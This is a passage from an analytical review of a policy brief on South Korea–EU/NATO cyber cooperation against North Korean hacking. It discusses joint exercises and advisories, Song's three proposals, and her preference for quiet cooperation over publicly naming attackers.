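Without the $2.17 billion, Song's case for a growing threat to Europe rests on the IT workers and on espionage. ENISA documents both, including campaigns that used job offers to reach people in defence, aerospace and energy. Song also calls it highly probable that North Korean hackers have deepened their cooperation with Russian groups since the two countries signed a treaty in June 2024, but she describes no joint operation. She says ENISA urged the EU and NATO to treat North Korea as a current threat to European security, but its short passage on North Korea only describes groups, methods and targets.

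Other analysts share her concern. An Asan Institute brief argues that North Korea's part in the war in Ukraine should bring South Korea closer to Europe and NATO, especially on cyber and information matters. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) devoted a 2026 podcast to North Korea's growing threat to Europe.

### Exercises and advisories

Song can point to a substantial record of cooperation. In November 2024 South Korea and the EU adopted a Security and Defence Partnership with fifteen areas of work, including cybersecurity and foreign information manipulation. South Korean teams had joined European and NATO exercises well before that:

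| Exercise | Organiser | South Korea's part, according to Song |
|---|---|---|
| Locked Shields | NATO's cyber defence centre of excellence | Since 2019; eleven institutions and over sixty people in 2023 |
| CyberNet | The Netherlands | Since 2022; joint Dutch–Korean team won in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Cyber Coalition | NATO Allied Command Transformation | Since November 2023 |
| Defence Cyber Marvel | Britain | Joint British–Korean team won in 2024 and 2025; South Korea hosted the 2025 exercise |

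The victories are good evidence of technical skill and teamwork, but weaker evidence of how much the governments would tell each other in a real attack, when one of them might have to reveal that it had been reading an enemy's messages.

South Korea has also issued joint warnings about North Korean hackers. It published one with Britain in November 2023 on attacks through software suppliers, one with Germany in February 2024 on espionage, and one with Britain and the United States in July 2024 on spying against military and medical targets. In 2024 it joined Japan, Singapore and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) in guidance on "living off the land". Hackers who do this use legitimate tools already on the victim's computers, so there is little unfamiliar software for security programs to detect.

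### Three proposals

Song would build on this record with a regular Euro–Pacific Cyber Defence Exercise for governments and companies. She would also add tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a crisis instead of defending a simulated network, on subjects such as disinformation, hybrid threats and attacks on space systems. These could address a gap in technical contests, since a team may be able to clean an infected server while ministers still disagree about what to tell the public. The wider participation she wants is only partly new, because South Korean energy and financial organisations already took part in Locked Shields in 2023.

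Her second proposal combines a joint Cybersecurity Vision Statement with a Euro–Pacific Information Fusion Centre, where the two sides would pool intelligence on threats, warn each other early and coordinate their responses. The statement would be easy to sign, but the more useful centre would be far harder to set up because its members would have to agree on who may see secret material and what happens if somebody leaks it. Song does not say where the centre would be, who would pay for it or which agencies would join.

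Her third proposal is to make more use of NATO's format with its four Indo-Pacific partners, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Song suggests they could jointly fund cybersecurity projects in Southeast Asia as development aid, a subject she also raised in her lecture. This is the easiest proposal to begin because the format already exists. However, NATO and the EU have different members and powers, and Song does not explain how work in the NATO format would fit with South Korea's partnership with the EU.

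It is unclear whether South Korea or the EU has adopted any of the three since November 2025.

### Cooperation before naming attackers

Song ends the brief by favouring practical cooperation over "naming and shaming", in which a government publicly accuses another state of an attack. She calls such accusations symbolic and would rather the military and intelligence services of both sides worked together directly. She sees Seoul's diplomatic caution towards the major powers in its region as the main obstacle to closer cooperation.

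This is an odd conclusion after her praise for the joint warnings, which she lists among the main achievements and credits with making South Korea's cyber diplomacy more visible and credible. Kim likewise counts naming and shaming, along with sanctions, as evidence of Seoul's firm stance. But the three warnings for which Song gives dates all concern North Korea. Seoul risks little by accusing Pyongyang, but accusing Beijing could do it serious harm. Quiet cooperation would let South Korea help its partners against Chinese hackers without a public quarrel.

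A technical argument also supports her position. States often work through criminals or contractors, which makes it harder to prove who ordered an attack. SWP's *Hand and Glove* therefore recommends sharing more information and developing responses that do not depend on a political decision to accuse anyone. For example, a company can block a malicious server without knowing which government paid for it.

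Song's preference is harder to apply to disinformation, because its target is the public. If readers believe a website is an ordinary local newspaper, the most useful thing a government can tell them may be who runs it. The National Cyber Security Center did this in 2023, when it published its findings on the Chinese websites. If it had shared them only with other intelligence services, the sites' readers would have had no warning.
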